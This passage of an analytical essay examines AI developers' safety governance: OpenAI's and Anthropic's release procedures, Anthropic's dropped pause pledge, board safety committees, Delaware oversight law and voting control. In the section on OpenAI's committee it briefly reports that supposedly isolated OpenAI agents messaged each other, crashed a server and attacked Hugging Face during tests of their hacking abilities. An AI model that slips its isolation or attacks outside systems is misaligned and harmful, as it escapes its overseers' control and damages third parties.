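That last rule sensibly prevents the group from delaying a launch by failing to meet, which would give it a veto nobody had agreed to. But it also lets an executive who expects an unwelcome recommendation go ahead without waiting for one. A better version would set the group a deadline and let the executive decide alone only after the deadline had passed.

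The board can reverse a decision. It can also, with its safety committee, delay a launch until the company has dealt with their concerns, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). However, the framework does not give the advisory group a right to refer a disputed launch to the board. The directors can ask for reports and review decisions, but they have to know which launches to ask about. OpenAI could add this right to escalate with very few new procedures.

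Record-keeping is a relatively strong part of OpenAI's process. The company documents the group's reasoning, lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, and promises to publish its reasons for major releases. But a former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". OpenAI also does not name the group's members in the framework.

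Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall that the company had updated the framework but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models that had been given extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. The framework still mentions testing such versions as an option, mainly for models that outsiders will be able to modify.

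Outsiders also depend on OpenAI to publish on time. The company launched Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, which described it as a frontier model. OpenAI may well have finished the tests before the launch, but the public couldn't check until the report appeared.

### Anthropic's procedure

At Anthropic, the safety side takes part in the final decision. Under the July 8 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still judge together whether the company has assessed its risks properly and whether its plans to develop and release models can go ahead. This comes close to giving the officer a veto, although the policy still has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

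The main document is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and the riskiest internal ones, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Specialists draft it, and colleagues then look for weaknesses. A new model does not automatically get a new report. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, but Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets that test. A reader may therefore have to consult several documents to work out when Anthropic approved a particular model.

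The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, receive the report and the colleagues' criticisms promptly after the report is approved. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive and the officer had to share with them any decision to proceed with a model above a threshold "before moving forward". That gave directors a chance to object before the model was released, which the current version doesn't guarantee.

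The one important exception is that the board and the trust must both approve the report when a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models already pose much of the same risk, so Anthropic's would add little. This is a good place to require their consent, because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument convincing. The officer makes the judgement calls on how to apply the policy, so he would presumably decide whether the argument had played a major role.

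OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, but the rule does not require the board's approval.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 version | Anthropic, July 2026 version |
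|---|---|---|
| When staff write an assessment | Before each release that might reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't cover | Every three to six months, and for significantly more capable models |
| Power of the safety side | An advisory group recommends | The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive and the officer together |
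| What the board does | Can review and reverse a decision | Hears of a decision promptly, and must approve when the case depends heavily on rivals' risks |
| Who sees the reasoning | Employees can ask for a summary | At least 200 employees get the full report |

Neither company has a detailed public rule for withdrawing a model after launch. OpenAI will review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they are failing, and its advisory group can fast-track urgent cases, but Anthropic's 2025 policy went further.

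### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide immediately, the chief executive and the officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as the withdrawn one until its security met the required standard.

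Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the United States government to act.

Anthropic removed the pledge when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. It now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that accompanies a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic would then delay until it matched them.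 In April, the company clarified that it can also pause in any other circumstances.

One reason Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite was that thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

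Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that the model had not reached one of the company's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Anthropic's other reasons were external. It said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged security against the most capable state hackers to be "currently not possible". It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research.

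The old policy may also have given Anthropic a reason to fool itself. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that declaring a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. When test results are ambiguous, as they were for biology, that incentive could easily determine the company's decision.

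Chris Painter, the policy director at the testing nonprofit METR, said the change showed that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. He thought methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

Williams and Freund thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They also thought that a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else, but a report admitting high risk would not. They worried that other companies would weaken their own rules without adding anything in return. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe that the promise was firmer than the footnote made it.

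Even so, they ended up more positive than they had started. Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards. They also valued the new reports, especially for covering models it uses only internally. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still thought it could have promised more on its own, such as requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

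Much of the disagreement depends on whether a pause by one company reduces the danger. A pause achieves little if a rival will release an equally capable model within a month, unless it persuades others to act, but if the nearest rival is a year behind, the company gains a year to improve its safeguards. Anthropic gave up the pledge because it predicted that careful developers would pause and careless ones would overtake them. That prediction may be right, but Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

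Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead is a reasonable response to this argument, but the company judges its own lead. A company that wants to launch can usually find a rival who seems close. The old pledge had a similar weakness, since the chief executive and the officer also decided whether the safeguards were good enough. But it required people who wanted to release a model above a threshold to show that it was safe enough. Outside those two situations, the new rule lets them admit that the risk is high and argue that the benefits justify it, so the board's approval matters more. Williams and Freund's proposal would extend that approval to every model above a set level, whatever argument the company uses. This might require a few extra board meetings a year.

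### Loosened limits at xAI

xAI seems to have prioritized a more popular product over safety objections when it loosened Grok's limits on sexual material and built an image editor into X. X's safety staff gave warnings, but managers could ignore them.

According to The Decoder, a former employee told The Verge, a technology news site, that many people at xAI had become disillusioned with Grok's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. A second former employee said that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk had deliberately pushed to make the model less restricted. The report also includes the remark "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." However, Musk said that some of the recent departures were part of a restructuring to make the company work faster.

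Unhappy former employees may exaggerate, and "zero safety" can't be literally true of a company that had a safety team, however small. If their account is broadly right, Musk set the direction, but it doesn't show who approved the image editor or whether anyone objected in writing. A dated record of the decision would have shown both.

A stronger formal rule might not have helped much. Escalation works only if the directors are willing and able to overrule the chief executive, and a veto works only if he can't replace the person who holds it. Few people will put their dissent in writing if they think they keep their jobs by staying quiet. A condition on the launch might have had a better chance, because Musk would still have got his product. For example, xAI could have released the editor without the ability to alter photographs of real people, and added that ability only after testers had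 tried and failed to misuse it.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

In early August, OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's cyber abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. The public had learned a few weeks earlier that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The company had strong commercial reasons to hurry. It was preparing for a stock-market listing, and its sales had reached a rate of more than $40 billion a year, according to The Next Web.

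At that level, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development, not just slow it, until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. Whether slowing down was enough therefore depends on which safeguards it had specified by August. Either way, the episode is evidence that a threshold set in advance can affect a valuable product, even at a company where the safety side only advises.

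A skeptic could argue that the slowdown was a smaller commercial sacrifice for OpenAI than it seems. After the attack, another incident might have damaged the listing more than a late model would, so caution and commercial interest may have favored the same choice. If so, the decision was no less correct, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI will do when a model looks dangerous and nothing has recently gone wrong.

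As of August 18, OpenAI had not said who made the decision. Under the framework, Sam Altman or someone he designated would have made it, but the board could also have ordered it. If Altman acted on the advisory group's recommendation, the decision depended on his being willing to listen, and a different chief executive might have launched. If the board overruled him, it can hold back a launch without his agreement. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the title of the person who decided and whether the advisory group had recommended the same thing, neither of which would help a hacker.

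## Making a board safety committee work

The board can overrule a chief executive who wants to launch a product, but its few meetings a year also have to cover budgets, hiring and funding rounds. A board safety committee is a small group of directors who oversee product safety for the rest of the board. They have time to read the safety officer's whole recommendation, and they can meet at short notice.

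A board safety committee can do things that no manager can. It can refuse a launch that the chief executive has approved, and it can advise the full board to replace her. It can also review her past release decisions, which would be awkward for anyone who works for her. But its members work part-time and rely on evidence from other people. A good charter, the document in which the board sets out the committee's powers, mostly makes up for that weakness.

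### What to put in the charter

Suppose the chatbot company with 2 million conversations a day has seven directors and wants three of them on a safety committee. None of the three should work for the company. The chief executive can attend to answer questions but should leave before the committee makes decisions.

It is harder to decide whether an investor's director should sit on the committee, because that director has reasons both to hurry a launch and to be careful. If a fund owns 10% of a $5 billion company and a delay takes 1% off the company's value, the fund loses $5 million on paper. It could lose far more in a scandal. One investor on a committee of three seems reasonable, provided the other two members have no large stake in the launch.

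At least one committee member has to understand test results well enough to ask, for example, how the testers chose the 5,000 conversations used in a test. The others can bring different experience. Someone who has run safety at a hospital or an airline will know how staff hide bad news, which a machine-learning professor may not.

The committee should be able to delay, restrict or withdraw a product by majority vote, without asking the full board. Any one member could hold a launch for five working days, to allow time to persuade a colleague. The charter could let the full board reverse a delay after 30 days, by a recorded vote with reasons. If the board could reverse it the same afternoon, the committee would in effect only advise, and if the board could never reverse it, two people could block the company's main product indefinitely.

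Committee members should receive the safety officer's recommendation in her own words, at the same time as the chief executive, and meet her privately each time she makes one. They also need to hear about some events when no launch is pending. For example, the company might have to tell them within 48 hours if someone is seriously injured or a model gets out of its test environment.

The committee also needs money for its own advisers, because the company's lawyers and engineers take instructions from its executives. A technical expert who charges $3,000 a day and spends four days on each of eight major launches a year costs $96,000 annually. A company worth billions could easily afford this, but a startup funded only by its seed round might prefer to pay for a day or two before its riskiest launch.

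At a company that launches often, the safety committee should meet before each major launch rather than quarterly. With quarterly meetings, a product that is ready on a random day would wait six and a half weeks on average for the next one, and few executives would accept that delay. If the company has eight major launches a year and each takes five hours of reading and discussion, a member would spend 40 hours a year on them.

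The minutes should record who presented, which documents the members saw, what they asked, what they decided and who disagreed. A page is usually enough. Without this record, the members will struggle to remember a year later why they accepted a risk, and a court may conclude that they never discussed it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. OpenAI (2024) listed four directors: Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Five senior technical staff joined them. Counting Altman, six of the nine original members worked for the company. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) describes Altman as the committee's leader, but OpenAI's announcement lists Taylor in that role.

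This first committee had plenty of expertise and little independence. It could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman sat on both.

In September 2024, after the committee's 90-day review of the company's safety processes, OpenAI removed Altman, Taylor and the staff members from the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June, stayed on. OpenAI made the committee responsible for approving the company's safety framework and promised it reports on models before and after release.

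OpenAI wrote that the new committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", including by delaying them. It was unclear whether the committee and the board could each delay a launch, or whether the committee needed the board's agreement.

The agreements of October 2025 are clearer about the committee's authority. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments in return for not objecting. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can order the company to reduce a model's risks or stop its release altogether, even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the power in nearly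 the same terms.

A chatbot could satisfy OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and still harm its users' mental health, so the power to halt a model that has passed every threshold is valuable. Kolter, who leads the committee, considers such cases part of its work. He told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that it deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues".

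Neither agreement mentions a need for the full board's consent, so the committee can probably act alone. The California agreement also promises it a contract with "an effective approval right" over the company's safety actions. Read literally, this is stronger than a power to halt, because the company would need approval before going ahead. But OpenAI hasn't published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The approval right is also supposed to match "current practice", which outsiders don't know, and Kolter spoke only of being able to "request delays". The nonprofit's board could change the committee's powers, though it must notify California's attorney general before any material change.

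When making safety decisions, the committee's members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. An earlier review by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that monitors the restructuring, pointed out that this rule covers every decision the committee makes. The rule makes it harder to argue for a launch because investors expect it. An executive could still argue that a delay would let a less careful rival get ahead, which is both a commercial worry and an argument about the mission. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its pledge to pause.

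Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and he receives the same safety information as its directors. That doesn't help if executives keep the directors uninformed too. In that case, the regular contact between the committee and OpenAI's safety staff that the company promised in 2024 would be more useful, if the company has kept that promise.

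### How the committee has used its power

Early opinions of the arrangement differed. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the agreements. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter would not say at the time whether the committee had ever held back a model.

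He testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," and said the committee had met no pushback. It had also caused delays by asking for more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript, and The Verge reported the two requests during the trial.

There is now public evidence, which Weissman did not have in 2025, that the committee has used its power to delay. The evidence is thin. Kolter did not name the models or give the dates, reasons or length of the delays. A lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked for little. There is no public record of the committee stopping a launch that Altman was determined to make.

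The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested the committee in a different way, because it did not involve a launch. In May, OpenAI staff had noticed that supposedly isolated agents were messaging each other. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the agents' hacking abilities but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, days before the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee any of this. OpenAI says the committee will oversee its investigation.

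The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it had the authority to step in, but it may have lacked information. With a 48-hour rule for reporting incidents, it might have learned of the server crash before the tests resumed. Somebody would also have had to explain that the agents had caused the crash, because directors who read only that a server had crashed would probably not have looked into it further.

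Staffing is another weakness. In 2025 Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode, a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff. A year later, Not For Private Gain, whose authors include Calvin, found no public sign that anyone worked for the committee full-time. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable, so if the committee has no staff, it may not have asked for any.

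Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the committee and the nonprofit's board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable. Someone with those views has good reason to use the committee's power to delay. He also wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is difficult while the committee's decisions stay confidential. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of its delays, with a sentence on the reason for each, without revealing much of use to a competitor.

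### Getting around a safety board

OpenAI had an earlier review body, the Deployment Safety Board, which it shared with Microsoft. Despite its name, it was not a committee of directors. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in the Musk trial that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

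Campbell did not think this model was very risky, but she was concerned that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". She has a point, because staff who see a harmless product skip its review learn that the review is optional. If a small trial does not need a full review, the rules should exempt such trials in advance. When a developer gives its model to a partner, the contract should require the reviewers' approval before launch, because the reviewers cannot otherwise stop a launch on the partner's website.

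Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a second way around the reviewers. She said in a deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, probably the same board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Murati now runs a competitor, and Altman could have misunderstood the lawyers. Either way, a company can prevent the problem by accepting an exemption only if the lawyer sends it to the reviewers in writing.

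A board safety committee that relies on the chief executive for its information has no protection if the chief executive isn't candid. The OpenAI directors who briefly dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 complained that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The simplest safeguard is a release system that prevents engineers from switching on a major product until the committee's approval is recorded in it.

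### The oversight duty in Delaware law

Directors also have a legal reason to set up some form of safety oversight. Most venture-backed companies incorporate in Delaware, whose courts hold that directors must try in good faith to learn about serious risks to the company, especially the risk that it breaks the law.

The duty comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware Court of Chancery decision. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after authorities accused its employees of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The court approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but wrote that a board must make sure the company has a system for reporting such problems to the directors. It also called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win with.

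A plaintiff can win by showing either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. In both cases the plaintiff must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and were not merely careless.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the most useful case for a startup because it concerned a company, Blue Bell, with essentially one product, ice cream. In 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to its ice cream killed three people, and the company had to recall everything it sold and lay off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder obtained board records and found no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the minutes contained no sign that these reached the directors.

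Blue Bell argued that it had safety manuals and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that this was management's work and did not show that the directors had tried to oversee food safety. Food safety was "mission critical" for an ice-cream company, so the board needed its own system for monitoring it. The court let the case go ahead, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

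The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors did not discuss it regularly. They also allegedly treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court let the claim proceed on both grounds. Insurers paid most or all of the $237.5 million settlement.

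In both cases the court was only deciding whether the suit could continue, so it assumed the shareholders' allegations were true, and they were never tested at trial.

Most of these suits fail much earlier. The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder must first persuade the court that the directors cannot fairly decide whether to sue themselves. She must also give detailed facts before she can question witnesses, usually with only the minutes and other board papers to work from. Courts are also reluctant to punish directors for ordinary business risks. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, partly because the directors had not allowed the company to break any law. AI products may likewise cause many harms without the company breaking a specific law.

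A startup's directors are even less likely to face a shareholder claim for breaching this duty. The main shareholders often sit on the board, and a sale of the company usually ends a shareholder's right to bring such a claim. Any damages go to the company, not to the people its product hurt. The duty is therefore a weak deterrent until a company goes public and has thousands of outside shareholders.

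Directors can still meet this duty with little effort. If a user of the chatbot company's product died, and a year of minutes covered only revenue and hiring, the case would look a lot like Blue Bell's. If the minutes showed that the directors had read the test results, argued about them and chosen a limited launch, a plaintiff would probably lose even though the decision turned out badly. The Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers owe a similar duty within their own areas, so the safety officer has her own reason to make sure serious warnings reach the board.

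A committee can meet its legal duty without being effective. One that met twice a year and asked weak questions would probably satisfy a court. The law may also discourage candour, because directors who ignored a clear warning are easier to sue than directors who ignored a vague one. A cautious lawyer might therefore want to soften the safety officer's report, which is another reason for the charter to require that the committee receive her original text.

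### How committees fail

A director or investor who can see a committee's records can often tell that it is failing before anyone gets hurt.

| How the committee fails | What the records show |
|---|---|
| It approves everything | Many launches, but no delay, condition or request for more evidence |
| It hears too late | Meetings that take place after the launch date, or papers that arrive the night before |
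| It hears only from executives | The safety officer never presents and never meets the members alone |
| It cannot judge the evidence | Questions about press coverage and deadlines, but none about how the testers worked |
| The company goes around it | Pilots, partner launches or "minor" updates with no committee decision |
| It looks only at launches | An accident during testing first appears in the minutes after outsiders have reported it |
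| The other directors stop paying attention | The full board accepts the committee's reports without discussion |

None of these signs is proof. A committee may approve everything because the company is careful and delays its own products before anyone has to ask. One way to find out is to choose two past approvals and ask the members what would have made them refuse, since members who reviewed the products carefully will be able to answer.

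A committee can also interfere too much. Directors who enjoy the role may start to redesign products or ask for one more study before every launch. This would appear in the records as repeated delays that led to no changes. Managers would then have good reason to resent the committee and would probably tell it less.

### Boards of three or five

A board of three, often two founders and an investor, should usually oversee product safety as a full board instead of forming a committee. With that makeup, any committee of two would include a founder, and a committee of three would be the same as the board. The directors can put safety on every agenda, hold a call before each major launch, and ask the investor to meet privately with the safety officer. If the product could seriously injure someone, they could also let the investor delay a launch for five working days. Delaware allows a committee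 of one director, so the board can give the investor this power formally.

A board of five might have two founders, two investors and an independent director. It can form a useful safety committee once at least two directors from outside the company have time for the work, and one of them, or a paid adviser, can interpret test results. Without such people, a committee would add little and would give the other directors an excuse to stop thinking about safety.

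The number of launches also affects whether a board needs a safety committee. Suppose the full board meets four times a year for three hours and spends half an hour on each major launch. Eight launches would take four of its twelve hours, which is a lot but manageable. Twenty would take ten, and the board would have to neglect either safety or its other work. A company with few launches may still want a committee if its product is dangerous, or if the directors find it hard to question the chief executive while she is in the room.

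The 50-person tutoring company, with three directors and a few launches a year, doesn't need a committee, but it probably will by the time it has 200 people and four product teams. Even then, the full board should still approve the safety limits and discuss the committee's report at each meeting.

The easiest time to prepare for a safety committee is before a funding round closes, when founders and investors are still negotiating board seats. They can reserve one for an independent director who understands the technology. After the round, someone would have to give up a seat or agree to a larger board.

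## Who controls the board: founders, investors, trusts and foundations

Whoever elects independent directors, including those on a board safety committee, can usually remove them too. Even if the committee's charter lets it delay a launch, a shareholder with enough votes can replace its members. How secure they are therefore depends on who elects the directors and how easily that can change.

### Votes, seats and vetoes

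An ordinary share carries one vote. Some founders hold a special class of shares with more votes, often ten each, which lets them sell most of the company and keep control. Suppose the founder of the chatbot company owns 15% of the shares at ten votes each, and everybody else has one vote per share. Of every 100 shares, her 15 carry 150 votes and the other 85 carry 85, so she has 150 of 235 votes, or about 64%.

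Under Delaware law, a shareholder with most of the votes can normally remove directors without giving a reason, often by signing a document instead of calling a meeting. If the safety committee delayed her new chatbot by three weeks, a founder with that many votes could remove all three committee members that afternoon, elect three friends and launch the next morning. The charter requires the full board to wait 30 days before reversing a delay, but the new directors could rewrite the charter. The founder may never have to go this far, because members who know she could replace them may settle for a shorter delay, and she can quietly drop the most stubborn one at the next election.

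A funding round can change who has this power. In each round in the table, the company sells new shares that carry one vote each and make up a fifth of the company after the sale.

| | Founder's share of the company | Founder's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 15% | 63.8% |
| After one round | 12% | 57.7% |
| After two rounds | 9.6% | 51.5% |
| After three rounds | 7.7% | 45.4% |

The founder loses her voting majority when her stake falls below one-eleventh of the company, about 9.1%. She can also lose it all at once if the investors in the first of these rounds insist on ten votes per share, which would leave her 12% stake with 31% of the votes and give them 52%. The committee then depends on the new investors, who may be more or less patient than she is.

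Votes alone don't determine who controls a private company's board, because founders and investors usually sign an agreement that divides up the seats. A founder with 64% of the votes may have promised to elect two directors whom the investors choose, and she can't remove them without breaking that agreement. The agreement can also help a safety committee if it requires both the founder and the investors to consent to removing the independent director, because neither side acting alone can then remove the director for an unwelcome vote.

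Investors also negotiate vetoes, typically over a sale of the company, changes to its certificate of incorporation (its founding document), and new shares that rank ahead of theirs. These vetoes protect the investors' money and seldom cover product launches. One of the few visible examples is at Anthropic, whose board before its listing included one director elected by investors, Yasmin Razavi. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer loops, found that under an earlier certificate some decisions needed either that director's approval or the votes of 61% of the board, which means five directors on a board of seven. Anthropic kept the list of these decisions in a private agreement, so outsiders don't know whether any concerned safety.

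### The public benefit corporation

A founder who wants to protect a safety mission from investors often starts by making the company a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic states its public purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing. OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since its restructuring in October 2025.

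Public benefit corporation status lets directors put safety ahead of profit but does little to require it. A board that delays a model can cite the company's public purpose to shareholders who object. But a board that launches early can argue that a useful product also benefits humanity, and Delaware courts will accept the balance that informed and disinterested directors strike unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it.

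Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so somebody hurt by the product cannot use this law. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion was about $19 billion worth. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the listing price of $83. A pension fund or a rich critic could afford that, so it became much easier to bring a case on the day Anthropic listed, though no easier to win one.

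A company can also drop public benefit status fairly easily. Since 2020, a Delaware company has needed only the board's approval and an ordinary majority of the votes, unless its governing documents require more. A founder with 64% of the votes and a friendly board can do it in a day. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had given up the status by May 2024. The legal form alone gives a safety committee little protection, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have added a separate body that chooses directors.

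### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. This power comes from its single Class T share, which pays nothing and carries no vote on most other matters. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*.

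This gives Anthropic's board safety committee a protection that the chatbot company's committee lacks. In October 2026 the members of Anthropic's committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The trust appointed Narasimhan, and loops infers that it also appointed Liddell. If so, the founders cannot vote either man off the board for delaying a model.

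The trustees' own knowledge of AI safety is less reassuring. In July 2026 the four trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge; and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, whose appointment was reported in Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That description is fair, but trustees who pick directors don't have to read test results themselves, as long as they can recognise people who can and notice when those people are unhappy. According to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so it mostly works through the directors it picks and the advice it offers. Anthropic must also notify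 the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else.

A vacant board seat can weaken Anthropic's trust as much as a hostile shareholder can. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board, as Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in a review of the trust's influence. In May, Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, stepped down. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties. The seat was still vacant on October 7, according to loops. For about five months, Amodei could have settled a split between the trust's directors and the others in his own favour, unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by appointing a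 new director. A deadline for filling vacancies, perhaps 60 days, would prevent another vacancy this long.

The listing gave the founders new power alongside the trust. Through a company called Founder LLC, they hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Before the listing, investors elected one of those three. The founders' percentage stays the same however many new shares Anthropic sells, so their vote can't be diluted in the way the table above shows. The seven co-founders owned about 1.7 billion ordinary shares at the end of September, according to the prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is roughly 13% of the shares outstanding at the listing.

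Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders. Amodei therefore can't use the 50.1% alone. Another of the founders is Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic made its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. A safety officer who is also one of the controlling shareholders is in a far stronger position than Gruendel was at Figure, but is hardly neutral about whether to launch a product.

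The trust's main weakness is that others can override it. According to loops, under Anthropic's certificate nobody can convert the Class T share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. From this, loops concluded that any way around the trust must be in its trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, Fortune (2026) reported. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote on such matters through another special class of shares, Class E, and each person's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

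If this reading is right, the trust can still dismiss a chief executive through its directors, but the decision may not last if the founders and employees both want him back. This has some merit, because four or five trustees could make a bad mistake, and people who have promised their shares to charity seem a reasonable group to correct it. But the trust is weakest when the founders and staff agree on something dangerous, which could easily happen at a company whose employees believe that rivals are less careful.

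The founders' extra votes eventually lapse. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust keeps its seats, and the board then divides into three groups elected in different years, so a hostile shareholder would need at least two elections to replace most of the directors the trust does not choose.

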